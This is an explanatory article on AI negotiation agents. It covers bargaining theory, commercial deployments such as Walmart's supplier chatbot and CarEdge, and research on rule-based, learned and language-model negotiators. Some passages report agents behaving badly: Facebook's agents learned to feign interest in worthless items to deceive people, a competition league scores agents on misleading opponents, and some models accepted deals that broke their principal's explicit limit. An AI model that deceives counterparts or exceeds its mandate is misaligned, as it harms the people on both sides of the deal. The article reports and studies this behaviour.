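# AI agents that negotiate: abilities, testing and the risks of using them

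## What is an AI negotiation agent, and what counts as a good deal?

An AI negotiation agent is software that makes, answers and accepts offers on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The other side, human or AI, is its counterpart. The agent may negotiate a single number, such as the price of a used bicycle, or a contract with dozens of terms. Most current negotiation agents run on a language model, an AI model trained on text to read and write natural language, so they can bargain by chat, email or telephone.

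Research on negotiating software is older than language models. In *Automated Negotiation*, Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001) described negotiation as how a group of agents reaches an agreement acceptable to all of them. They required only that an agent be able to make proposals and respond to them. Economists have since put more emphasis on agents acting on people's behalf. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) treat AI agents as market participants that can search, negotiate and transact for human principals.

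Businesses already use AI negotiation agents. According to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), Walmart began renegotiating supplier contracts through Pactum's platform in 2022 because it had too many for human buyers to handle one by one. For consumers, *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists Pine AI, a service that phones companies to negotiate bills or cancel subscriptions, among the products now on sale.

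### Shopping bots, auction bidders and advisers

Several kinds of software resemble negotiation agents but don't negotiate. One is the fixed-price shopping bot, such as Google's "agentic checkout", which *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025) announced for the United States. The user names an item and a budget, and Google tracks the listed price without making the merchant a counter-offer. Once the price falls within the budget, Google can buy the item if the user confirms.

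An automated auction bidder is closer to a negotiation agent. On eBay, a user can enter a maximum and let the site raise the bid in increments, by just enough to keep the lead. The software must outbid rivals without exceeding the user's limit, but the auction's rules settle nearly everything else. It cannot offer to collect the item early in return for a discount, or ask the seller to add a lock. A negotiator rarely has a simple best strategy, but Jennings and colleagues point out that an auction can leave a bidder with no better strategy than to bid up to its true limit.

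Other tools advise a human negotiator, who still makes the offers. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared advice with delegation. In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, each with private values for the colours, and were offered the same language model in three forms. An "Advisor" suggested a move, a "Coach" criticised a move the player had drafted, and a "Delegate" played for them. Only the Delegate is a negotiation agent in the sense used here. Participants preferred the Advisor (44%) to the Delegate (19%), yet the groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had access to the Delegate. With the other two forms, players often altered or ignored proposals that would have produced larger joint gains. The study used only one stylised game, but it shows that whether the person or the model makes the move can affect the result, even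 when the model is the same.

In practice, the line between adviser and agent depends on the mandate, the stated limits within which an agent may commit its principal. An agent that needs approval for every acceptance is close to an adviser, while one authorized to close any sale above $40 can make deals itself.

### Who sits on the other side

The demands on a negotiation agent depend on whom it faces. A person may probe, flatter or invent a deadline to get information or concessions from the agent that its principal never authorised. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* focuses on this danger. Two agents can bargain with each other faster, and in far more negotiations, than people can. Vaccaro and colleagues invited 253 participants to write instructions for negotiation agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. They also had the agents negotiate with 259 people,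 who completed 1,550 negotiations.

The third setting is a market with many agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified market that the AI company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Agents based on its Claude models posted listings, haggled and closed sales with no human intervention, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. A market changes the bargaining because each side can deal with someone else instead. One agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and received $65 because several buyers bid the price up.

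### One bicycle, two limits

Suppose a seller will take no less than $40 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than $70. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. The range between them, $40 to $70, is the bargaining zone. If the seller's minimum were $80, there would be no zone, and the correct outcome would be no sale.

A reservation price usually reflects an outside option, which is what a side gets if there is no deal. Negotiation teachers call this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". If a dealer has already offered the seller $40 for the bicycle, the seller has no reason to take $39 from anyone else, and is indifferent between the dealer and another buyer who offers exactly $40. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School defines the reservation point as the point at which a side is indifferent between accepting a deal and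 pursuing its alternative. If the dealer raises the offer to $50, the seller's reservation price also rises to $50, even though the bicycle and the buyer are the same.

The surplus is the total gain from a deal, compared with no deal. If a seller would accept as little as $40 and a buyer would pay up to $70, then at a price of p dollars the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 70 − p. These gains add up to $30 whatever the price, so haggling over price alone moves money from one side to the other. At $65 the seller gains $25 and the buyer $5, while at $50 the seller gains $10 and the buyer $20. Getting a larger share of the surplus for one's own side is called claiming value. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) used the same accounting to test language models as bargainers.

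Creating value means making the surplus larger. Suppose delivery is worth $15 to the buyer and costs the seller $5. With delivery included, the buyer would pay up to $85 and the seller needs at least $45, so the surplus grows from $30 to $40. At $65 with delivery, each side gains $20. But a seller who had already secured $65 without delivery would lose $5 by adding it for free, and would add it only for a higher price. In contracts with many terms, each side likewise gives way on terms it values little in exchange for terms it values more.

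The buyer and the seller each know their own reservation price but have to guess the other's, and both have a reason to mislead. A seller who says "I can't go below $60" may be telling the truth or may be trying to get another $20. How much each side values delivery is also private, so they can miss a trade that would help both. In one conversation that Deng and colleagues printed, the buyer's limit was $1,100 and the seller's was $1,000. The seller's agent opened at $2,000, and later turned down an acceptable offer of $1,050 and asked for $1,200 to try to get more. The two sides eventually agreed, but the same tactic can lose a sale that both sides want, and private information limits how efficient any bargaining can be.

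### Nash's answer to where the price should land

Any price in the zone is possible, so theorists have looked for a principle that selects one. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, did not model the haggling itself. He set out conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet:

- No other available deal is better for both sides.
- If the two sides would choose a certain deal from a long list, they would still choose it from a shorter list that contains it.
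- If the situation is the same for both sides, they gain equally.

The outcome must also not depend on the units used to measure each side's satisfaction. Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions. Under that rule, the two sides choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, each measured relative to having no deal.

For the bicycle with delivery, the seller gains p − 45 and the buyer gains 85 − p. The product is

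(p − 45) × (85 − p) = 400 − (p − 65)²

which peaks at 400 when p is $65, the price at which each side gains $20. At $60 or $70 the product is 15 × 25, or 375. Without delivery the best it can reach is 15 × 15, or 225, at $55, so the rule also selects delivery.

| Deal | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Surplus realised | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $55, no delivery | $15 | $15 | $30 | 225 |
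| $65, no delivery | $25 | $5 | $30 | 125 |
| $65, with delivery | $20 | $20 | $40 | 400 |
| $80, with delivery | $35 | $5 | $40 | 175 |

Nash showed that the equal split arises when both sides can pay in cash and each extra dollar is worth about the same to them. Under barter, the gains can be unequal. In his own example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60, and no other swap gives a higher product. The ball is worth more to Bill than to Jack, so handing it over loses a little value, but it compensates Jack in place of cash.

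The rule also gives a better price to a side with a stronger outside option. If the dealer offers the seller $50 instead of $40, the surplus with delivery shrinks to $30 and the Nash price rises by $5 to $70. The two sides still gain equally, $15 each.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from a different set of four reasonable conditions and also arrives at a unique solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the bicycle sale both rules pick $65, but they differ if the buyer has only $60 in cash. Nash's rule then sets the price at $60 with delivery, for gains of $15 to the seller and $25 to the buyer. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the seller could have gained at most $20 (by selling for $60 without delivery) and the buyer at most $40, so the buyer should gain twice as much as the seller, which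 puts the price at about $58 with delivery. Mathematics alone cannot determine which rule is right.

Nash acknowledged that he was idealising bargainers as highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. Real negotiation agents don't reliably meet any of these conditions, so his solution is more useful for judging the deals they reach than for predicting them.

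### Good for whom?

People who call a deal "good" may have any of three standards in mind, and the bicycle shows how they come apart.

The more a deal improves on the principal's outside option, the better it is for the principal. For the seller, $80 with delivery is excellent. But money is only part of this. *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, by Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, draws on psychological research in which people also judged an agreement by whether they lost face, whether the other side listened and how it affected the relationship. One participant in Anthropic's market told his agent that "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". For him, getting an extra $10 from a colleague by bargaining hard might have been a bad result.

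A deal is good for both sides if each gains from it and no other deal would make both better off. The sale at $80 with delivery meets this standard, even though it is lopsided, because it achieves the full $40 of possible gain. The sale at $55 without delivery does not, because both people would be better off with delivery at any price between $60 and $70.

Fairness is a separate matter, since the same $55 sale splits the gains equally and is still wasteful. Deng and colleagues call the midpoint between the seller's cost and the buyer's value the "fair price", which is a convenient convention for measurement. But an equal split of the gains takes each side's outside options as given, and someone who must sell today because the rent is due has a poor outside option. Whether a fair deal should correct for that, or for a gap in the two agents' skill, is an ethical question that the midpoint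 does not answer.

Results in experiments also depend on which of these standards is used. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. The agents realised 95.4% of the possible surplus before any deduction for delay. But when models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer's average share ranged from 40% for OpenAI's models to 70% for Alibaba's.

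People may also judge a bad deal to be fair. In Anthropic's market, the same seller's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 represented the seller, and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. On a seven-point fairness scale where 4 meant balanced, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06.

### What the agent has to be able to do

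An agent first needs to know what its principal wants, and people are poor at spelling this out. They tire of questions, and many cannot put a number on a preference until they face a concrete choice, so Baarslag and colleagues suggest that agents ask during the negotiation, when an answer is most useful. The agents in Anthropic's market had only an interview of under ten minutes to work from, and one bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

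The agent also needs to infer what the counterpart wants. Jennings and colleagues explain that criticism and counter-proposals are more useful for this than a bare "no". For example, a buyer who replies "$55, or $65 if you bring it round" has revealed that delivery matters, and roughly how much. With that estimate, the agent can plan how far and how quickly to concede from its opening offer.

Besides stating numbers, an agent can give reasons, promise rewards or make threats, and a good argument may change what the counterpart is willing to accept. But any message can also give away information, so an agent has to explain itself without revealing its principal's limit. A buyer who learns that the seller would take $40 has little reason to offer $65. In Anthropic's market, one buyer's agent opened its search for a bicycle by announcing that it had up to $100 to spend. This may have done little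 harm among colleagues who all had the same $100 budget, but the same habit would cost the buyer money with a professional salesperson.

Finally, an agent must be able to walk away. Vaccaro and colleagues told their agents that they could leave without a deal. In preliminary runs with an early Gemini model, Deng and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated the minimum acceptable price as a target and compromised on it, so the researchers had to repeat in the instructions that the limit was absolute. Some newer models still have this problem. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiments, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest.

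## Why do laboratories and companies build agents that negotiate?

Bargaining tests several abilities of a language model together, because the agent has to plan its concessions, infer what its counterpart wants and put its offers into words. It also has to guess the other side's limit, whereas chess players can see the whole board. Researchers can still score the result easily by comparing the final price with the limit they gave the agent, without having to judge the quality of the conversation.

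MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) traces the design of the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues held at MIT to Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the late 1970s and early 1980s. Those used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The MIT contest added language and private information. OpenAI provided the models, and the agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the researchers measured the value an agent created jointly with its counterpart, the value it claimed for itself, the impression it made and how efficiently it negotiated. The published study covers more than 180,000 negotiations, up from about 120,000 in the 2025 version. Jared Curhan, who co-wrote it, told Walsh that the field needs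 "a new theory of AI negotiation", because some of the winning tactics came from research on people and others work only on language models.

Laboratories also want to see, for safety reasons, how agents with conflicting principals behave before negotiation between agents becomes common. Anthropic ran Project Deal, a market for its employees, to learn whether agents could represent both sides of a sale and whether stronger models would negotiate better deals than weaker ones. It does not recommend letting agents deal unsupervised outside an experiment. The company has also reportedly been exploring the legal and ethical limits of AI negotiation (Kern, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*). Its interest is partly commercial, since it sells the models that negotiation services would run on, and 46% of the participants it asked said they would pay for an agent like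 theirs.

Research on cooperative AI studies how agents can reach agreements that benefit all sides. Safety tests check for the harm agents do when their interests conflict, while this research focuses more on the gains they miss when their interests partly coincide. For example, two agents that argue only about the price of a bicycle will never discover that delivery would benefit both sides. An agent may also turn down a good deal because it doubts that the other side will keep its word. MIT Sloan describes a competition entrant named "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed that only winning mattered. So many counterparts walked away that it struggled to claim value even for itself. Cooperation can still hurt outsiders. If two sellers' agents agree to keep prices high, buyers pay more.

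### Contracts too small for a human buyer

Companies build these agents to negotiate contracts that would cost too much for people to negotiate. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms that often nobody negotiated. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), hiring enough buyers to bargain with them would have cost more than it gained. Walmart licensed Pactum's software in 2019, and its Canadian business began a three-month pilot in January 2021. Vaccaro and colleagues give a start date one year later.

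A person at the supplier negotiated with the chatbot by working through a structured script in a chat window. Walmart's staff decided beforehand what the chatbot could trade. It asked for early-payment discounts or more time to pay. In return, it could offer 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before ending a contract that Walmart could otherwise end without notice. It could also offer some suppliers the chance to sell more in exchange for a lower price. A notice period can create value because it may cost Walmart little while sparing a small firm a sudden loss of income. Slower payment is closer to a transfer, since the supplier has to wait for money it is owed. The pilot covered things Walmart uses itself, such as carts and fleet services, but not the goods it sells.

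MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* describes the outcomes of such tools as deterministic, so the buyer gets no surprises. They are therefore quite different from a language model that improvises its own offers. They can still have broad authority. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that Walmart's software negotiates replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval.

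Maersk, the Danish shipping company, uses a chatbot mainly for inland transport, where there is too little traffic to justify an auction. Maersk picks a supplier for a region in advance, and the chatbot negotiates when a delivery is needed. In *Pactum using AI to revolutionize shipping contract negotiations*, Pactum's chief explains that the software contacts local truckers a couple of weeks before the ship reaches port. The truckers get guaranteed volume, and Maersk doesn't have to find trucks at the last minute. Revilla and Saenz report that a human expert approves the final agreement.

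Vodafone, the British telecoms company, built its own procurement platform and launched it in July 2021. Vodafone lists contract negotiation among the platform's functions and admits suppliers by invitation only. Revilla and Saenz class its use for maintenance and operations contracts as semi-autonomous. Such software can accept clauses the company has already approved and move prices within set limits, while people keep the critical decisions. At the launch, TelcoTitans' *Smart shopping* reported that the platform was aimed at Vodafone's many small purchases and might eventually handle a quarter of the company's spending from start to finish.

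| Use | Reported savings | Suppliers that agreed | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart Canada, 2021 pilot | 1.5% | 64% of 89 | Harvard Business Review; one author led the project at Walmart |
| Walmart in four countries, by late 2022 | 3% | 68% of those approached | The same article |
| Walmart's chatbot, later account | 7–10% | Not given | MIT Sloan Management Review |
| Maersk, all automated negotiation | 7–8% | Not given | MIT Sloan Management Review |
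| Vodafone, maintenance and operations | "Significant", no figure | Not given | Revilla and Saenz |

Most of these figures come from the customer or the vendor, and none comes from a controlled test. Walmart had estimated that the pilot would pay for itself if 20% of suppliers agreed, so 64% was a clear success by that measure. But its buyers had chosen suppliers with obvious room for better terms, and the article doesn't compare them with similar suppliers handled by people. The later savings figures also don't match. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that Pactum also put Walmart's average at 3%. The 7–10% may cover different contracts or a later period, but MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't explain the gap.

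Maersk's 7–8% figure is weak evidence of how well its chatbot works, because it covers about $1 billion of annual spending and much of the automation consists of electronic auctions, in which suppliers bid against each other. Maersk had run more than 10,000 of these by June 2023. The company is not neutral either, since its venture arm took part in a $20 million funding round for Pactum, as Pulley (2022) reported in *Can AI Negotiate The Best Freight Rates?*. Pactum advertises a 96% success rate and 29% lower trucking rates in *a top 5 global logistics company achieves 29% lower trucking route rates*, but does not name the customer.

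Suppliers seem to like the chatbots, with some reservations. In Walmart's pilot, 83% of the suppliers interviewed liked being able to make a counter-offer, but only suppliers that had reached a deal were interviewed. Several wanted to meet face to face, and others found the script wordy and disliked being unable to go back a step. Pactum claims that 82% of suppliers preferred its software to a human.

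The evidence that the software can handle many negotiations is stronger than the evidence that it saves any particular amount. Negotiations in the pilot took 11 days on average, and the software can run 2,000 at once. Pactum says that more than 50 large companies now run $55 billion of spending through its platform. Smaller firms are interested too. Genuine Cable Group, an American company with 1,200 employees, planned to use a chatbot on deals as small as $10,000 a year, and the vendor would take its fee out of the savings. Genuine Cable's chief executive told MIT Sloan Management Review that he expects his customers to use chatbots to bargain with him.

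### What consumer agents can do in late 2026

In *Beyond Propensity*, Hunsaker, Zhang and Lee (2025) ran five studies with 5,881 Americans and found that 49.7% of adults would pay something to avoid negotiating. In a simulated car purchase, the price of avoiding it averaged $1,116.70, according to Moneywise's *Car buyers pay an average $1,100 extra just to avoid haggling*. Nautilus reports that the findings point more to fear of conflict and social stigma than to laziness. An agent could help with both the effort and the discomfort, because it writes the messages and the person it represents doesn't have to take part in the conversation.

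Car buying is the most developed consumer use of negotiation agents. The American company CarEdge launched one in July 2025 and charges $149 per car. The agent creates a temporary email address and phone number, writes to several dealers and bargains over the full price, including fees and taxes. The buyer can review each message or let the agent work alone. Canadian Auto Dealer's *The buyer brings backup* (2026) reports the company's unaudited figures of more than 137,000 negotiation sessions and roughly $40 million saved. That is about $290 a session, while CarEdge's chief executive, Zach Shefska, told Fortune in 2025 that the average user saved over $1,000. Both can be true if each buyer runs several sessions, but neither figure shows what buyers would have paid without the agent.

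The company also reports that buyers who let the agent run four or more rounds saved close to $3,000, while those who stopped at two saved about $1,300. The extra rounds may have produced the larger savings, or buyers may keep going when they see more to gain. Dealers never answered 32% of the agent's approaches.

Phone calls are harder. *Can AI Negotiate a Car Deal for Me?* (Shefska, April 2026) reports that dealers hang up on AI voices, refuse to bargain or quote inflated prices to test them. Shefska thinks a person still has to make the call and refuse the extras at signing, though he has an interest in saying so, since his company, CarEdge, charges $999 for a human negotiator. Other businesses may be more willing to talk to software. Meta launched Muse, a general-purpose personal agent, in September 2026, and NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a retired man in Houston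 who had it phone subscription services. Muse cancelled one subscription and negotiated a lower price for another, saving him about $500 a year in total. This is one user's account, and it doesn't show how much of the saving came from bargaining.

In much of what people call AI bargaining, the agent does not negotiate. The same man got a $54.11 refund on some shirts after Muse noticed that their price had dropped, but he asked the store for the money himself, using wording that Muse had suggested. Agents can also track prices and buy at the listed price, as Google's shopping bot does. Meta says that Muse checks with the user before it buys anything. According to Meta, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent in its first month and a half, and shopping is the most common use, but the company has not said how many of these agents haggle.

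Businesses can also refuse to deal with agents. The restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Kern warns that a car buyer with a capable agent may still be at a disadvantage, because the dealer can decide which prices to disclose and through which channels.

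### Most things have a price tag

One objection to building these agents is that many prices aren't negotiable. CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it* recounts that fixed prices have been the norm in American shops since the 1860s, when John Wanamaker introduced them in his Philadelphia department store. An agent gains nothing by haggling over a carton of milk if the shop sells it to everyone at the same price. Even in car sales there may be less to negotiate than it seems, because a dealer who already advertises the real price has little left to concede. Canadian Auto Dealer points out that CarEdge's agent mostly removes extras such as paint protection and window tint.

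Shops post fixed prices partly because haggling takes time and effort. Schrager (2026), in *AI is bringing haggling back to holiday shopping*, notes that posted prices were easier and more transparent than the bazaar, and felt fair. But a shop with a single price loses sales to buyers who would pay less than that price but more than the item costs to supply. If software makes bargaining nearly effortless, the shop could sell to those buyers without cutting the price for everyone. Schrager expects agents to bring some prices down, though she thinks they could bid up the price of scarce goods.

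There is little evidence so far that automated bargaining is changing how shops set prices. Consumer advocates worry about personalised pricing, in which a retailer uses data about a shopper to choose what to charge. That could end the common price tag without any bargaining, because the shopper may still face a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Schrager's example of a defence is an agent that finds a cheaper merchant, which is comparison shopping, not negotiation. Supplier contracts provide better evidence, since most of the small suppliers that Walmart's chatbot approached had never been able to negotiate actively with the company before.

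## How does an agent decide what to offer and what to say?

At each turn, a negotiation agent judges the counterpart's last offer and chooses its own next one. If it bargains in words, it also writes a message. Designers first wrote rules for choosing offers by hand. Later they trained neural networks on human bargaining, and most now give instructions to a general-purpose language model. Some recent agents still use a formula for the price, with a language model for the wording.

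### Rules for offering and accepting

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, set out a model that designers of rule-based agents still build on. Their example was a British Telecom process in which software agents for sales, design and other departments negotiated over the work needed to quote a customer a price for a network.

The agent needs a utility function, which gives every possible deal a score. One such function scores each term from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. Suppose a bicycle buyer gives price a weight of 0.8 and delivery a weight of 0.2, and the price score falls evenly from 1 at $30 to 0 at $70. Then $50 with delivery scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the buyer prefers it to $42 without delivery, which scores 0.56.

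An offer rule determines how fast the agent concedes. The best-known rule depends only on time. For a buyer it is

offer = opening + (limit − opening) × (t/T)^(1/β)

where t is the time elapsed, T is the deadline and β is a positive number that sets the shape of the curve. Halfway to the deadline, a buyer who opens at $30 with a limit of $70 offers 30 + 40 × 0.5^(1/β). That is $31.25 if β is 0.2, $50 if β is 1 and about $65 if β is 5.

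| Time used | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| 25% | $30.04 | $40.00 | $60.31 |
| 50% | $31.25 | $50.00 | $64.82 |
| 75% | $39.49 | $60.00 | $67.76 |
| All | $70.00 | $70.00 | $70.00 |

Researchers call an agent with β below 1 "Boulware" and one with β above 1 a "Conceder". The Boulware agent holds firm until the deadline is close, while the Conceder makes most of its concessions at the start.

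The acceptance rule follows from the offer rule. An agent accepts if the counterpart's offer scores at least as well as the counter-offer it was about to send. If a seller holds at $55, a buyer with β = 1 accepts once 62.5% of the available time has passed, when its own next offer would also be $55. A buyer with β = 0.2 accepts only after 91% has passed. As Faratin and colleagues note, an offer can become acceptable simply because time has passed.

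The value of holding firm depends on the other side. Suppose the seller opens at $80 with a limit of $40 and uses the same kind of formula. If both agents have the same β, they agree on $55 regardless of its value, and a low β only delays the deal. But a buyer with β = 0.2 facing a seller with β = 5 pays about $42. Designers therefore have a reason to make an agent stubborn, though a counterpart with an earlier deadline may leave before the two reach a deal.

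Other offer rules respond to events. An agent can imitate the counterpart, for example by raising its offer $5 after the seller comes down $5, which protects it from being exploited. It can also concede more slowly when many other sellers are available. Faratin and colleagues let an agent combine such rules. If the time rule gives an offer of $50, the imitation rule gives $42, and the agent weights the time rule three times as heavily, it offers $48.

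### Guessing what the counterpart wants

These rules don't require knowledge of the counterpart's preferences. But when a deal has several terms, an agent that can estimate those preferences can look for trades that help both sides. One method is Bayesian learning, in which the agent starts with several guesses and adjusts their probabilities after each offer. Suppose a buyer's agent starts with a 50% probability that delivery is cheap for the seller and a 50% probability that it is costly. It estimates that a seller would include delivery in the first offer 60% of the time if delivery is cheap and 10% of the time if it is costly. If the first offer includes delivery, the probability that delivery is cheap rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. The agent can then ask for delivery and concede a little on price.

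The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, or ANAC (2026), has tested agents on negotiations over several issues since 2010. Its aims include better strategies for bidding, accepting and modelling the opponent. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a tournament agent that estimates how stubborn its opponent is. If the opponent seems to be a Boulware type, which concedes late, then near the deadline the agent lowers the minimum score at which it will return to the opponent's best earlier offer, from 0.5 to 0.3. It doesn't do this against a hardliner that barely moves, because a failed negotiation hurts the hardliner's tournament result more than its own. That makes sense in a tournament, but a person who wants to buy a bicycle gains nothing from punishing a stubborn seller.

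Once agents model each other, they also have a reason to mislead each other. A buyer's agent might pretend to care about the colour of the bicycle so that it can later give up the colour in return for a lower price. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* made this kind of deception its task in 2026, scoring agents on the deal they reached and on how well they misled the opponent.

Rule-based agents need little computing power, and their designers can explain every offer and guarantee that none exceeds the limit. But they can't understand sentences. If a seller writes that he is moving house on Friday, a rule-based agent can't use that information unless a programmer has planned for it.

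### Facebook's "Deal or No Deal?"

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to negotiate in ordinary English without hand-written rules. The team, most of whom worked at Facebook, paid people online to divide small sets of books, hats and balls by chat, and collected 5,808 of these conversations. Each set was worth 10 points in total to each person, but neither could see how the other valued the items. Both got nothing if they failed to agree.

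The network was first trained to predict what a person with given values would write next. It produced fluent English but compromised too readily, because it was trained only to imitate people and not to get a good score.

The researchers then added two methods. The first was self-play training, in which the agent negotiated with a copy of the imitation model and learned to favor messages that had led to high scores. The second was planning during the conversation. The agent drafted ten possible messages and, for each, simulated five continuations of the conversation until they ended in a deal or failure. It then sent the message with the best average result.

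| Version | Agent's average score | Human counterpart's average score | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With self-play | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With simulated continuations | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

These averages count a failed negotiation as zero. The version with both methods outscored its human counterparts, but it scored lower than the version that used only simulated continuations, because 43% of its negotiations failed. It tended to repeat the same demand in different words. The simulated partner usually gave in, but many people preferred to walk away with nothing.

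The agents also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them. In one conversation, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent and the other items were worth nothing. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the human refused, it appeared to compromise by asking only for the hats, and scored the full 10 points. Nobody had programmed this tactic. The imitation model rarely produced such messages, because people in the original conversations were generally honest, but the training and planning selected for whatever led to a high score.

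The paper on Facebook's negotiating agents reports that their messages drifted away from human English when the researchers updated both agents during self-play, because the score depended only on how the items were divided. The researchers therefore kept one agent fixed and added a round of training on human conversations after every four rounds of self-play. The finished agents chatted with people in English. In the summer of 2017, some newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the agents down after they invented a secret language, but the drift was a known training problem with a simple fix.

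### Choosing the move before the words

He, Chen and colleagues (2018) thought the Facebook design made one network do too much, so in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* they split the work into three parts. A parser turns the counterpart's message into a simple move, so that "How about 150?" becomes "propose, price = 150". A manager then chooses the next move, such as a counter-offer of $245. Finally, a generator finds a sentence that a person wrote in a similar situation and fills in the new price.

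A team at Stanford collected 6,682 conversations in which people haggled over real Craigslist listings, and compared agents that learned to choose words with agents that learned to choose moves. Rewarding the word-level agent for its own gain made its language repetitive. Three sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote, and people rated it 1.7 out of 5 for human-likeness. They rated other people 4.3 and the move-level agent with the same reward 2.8.

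But it still learned to insist on its target price, and only 22% of its negotiations with people ended in a deal. He et al. attribute this to the simulated partner, which gave in after a few refusals, as Facebook's had. They got better results when a network chose the type of move and a hand-written rule set the price by splitting the difference. That agent got better prices than people did and reached a deal 75% of the time, compared with 91% for people. Meta later used a similar separation in CICERO, an agent for the board game Diplomacy that combines a language model with a planning module.

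Unlike rule-based agents, learned agents could hold a conversation. However, each had to be trained on thousands of human conversations about one kind of deal, so an agent trained to divide hats and balls could not negotiate a lease.

### Instructions, private reasoning and tools

A general-purpose language model already writes fluently and knows something about leases, so a developer can turn it into a negotiation agent by writing instructions. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a role, a reservation price and a formula for their gain. The instructions also included advice, such as to open aggressively and make smaller concessions as the limit approaches. Before each move, the agent writes out reasoning that the counterpart can't see, where it can estimate the counterpart's limit or check that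 an offer is profitable.

Developers usually add a scaffold, a program around the model that gives it memory, planning steps or tools. For instance, Bergemann and colleagues' agents could look up past prices. The scaffold in *PieArena* (2026) improved weaker models much more than frontier ones.

Private reasoning does not guarantee good bargaining. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about their counterpart's preferences. The agents described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but their results did not reliably improve. A rule-based agent with a model of its counterpart has a step that turns the estimate into an offer, while a language model has to work out that step for itself.

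When no formula sets an agent's concessions, their pace also depends on the model. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between five models released in 2025. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than the other sellers, giving up 55% of its remaining room per round. It took 77% of the surplus in its deals and still closed 95.6% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest among the buyers and took only 24.3% of the surplus. All five models had the same instructions, so developers can't assume that the same instructions will produce the same strategy in different models. Five models are too few, though, to show that the opening price caused the difference in results.

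### Why a binding offer needs its own channel

If a buyer's agent writes "I've seen these go for $60", it may be making an offer or only talking about the market. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving agents one command to make an offer at a stated price, another to accept or reject an offer, and a third to send a message, which cannot create a deal.

The researchers needed this partly so that they could compute each side's gain automatically, without asking a person or another model to interpret the conversation. The same information can serve as a reward in training. ANAC's new league for negotiations between agents and people also uses formal offers alongside a text channel, according to ANAC's *Call for Submissions*.

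A separate channel for offers also helps the principal, because ordinary software can check each offer against the limit before sending it. Instructions alone don't always prevent a bad deal. In negotiations with no bargaining zone, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss 11.5% of the time when selling to o3, despite an explicit rule against it. A simple check on the acceptance command could have blocked all of these sales, but it wouldn't stop an agent from revealing its limit in its messages.

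### Training a model to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues also tested whether training could improve small models. They used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The models first learned to imitate negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had held with itself. They then went through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a reward. In this stage, they negotiated each scenario with GPT-4.1 eight times and learned from the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

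Imitation increased the models' share of the surplus by 15 to 40 percentage points over their share before any training, but most models closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning raised the number of deals again and returned the share to roughly where it had started. When the larger model was selling to GPT-4.1, it closed 97.3% of possible deals before training, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after reinforcement learning.

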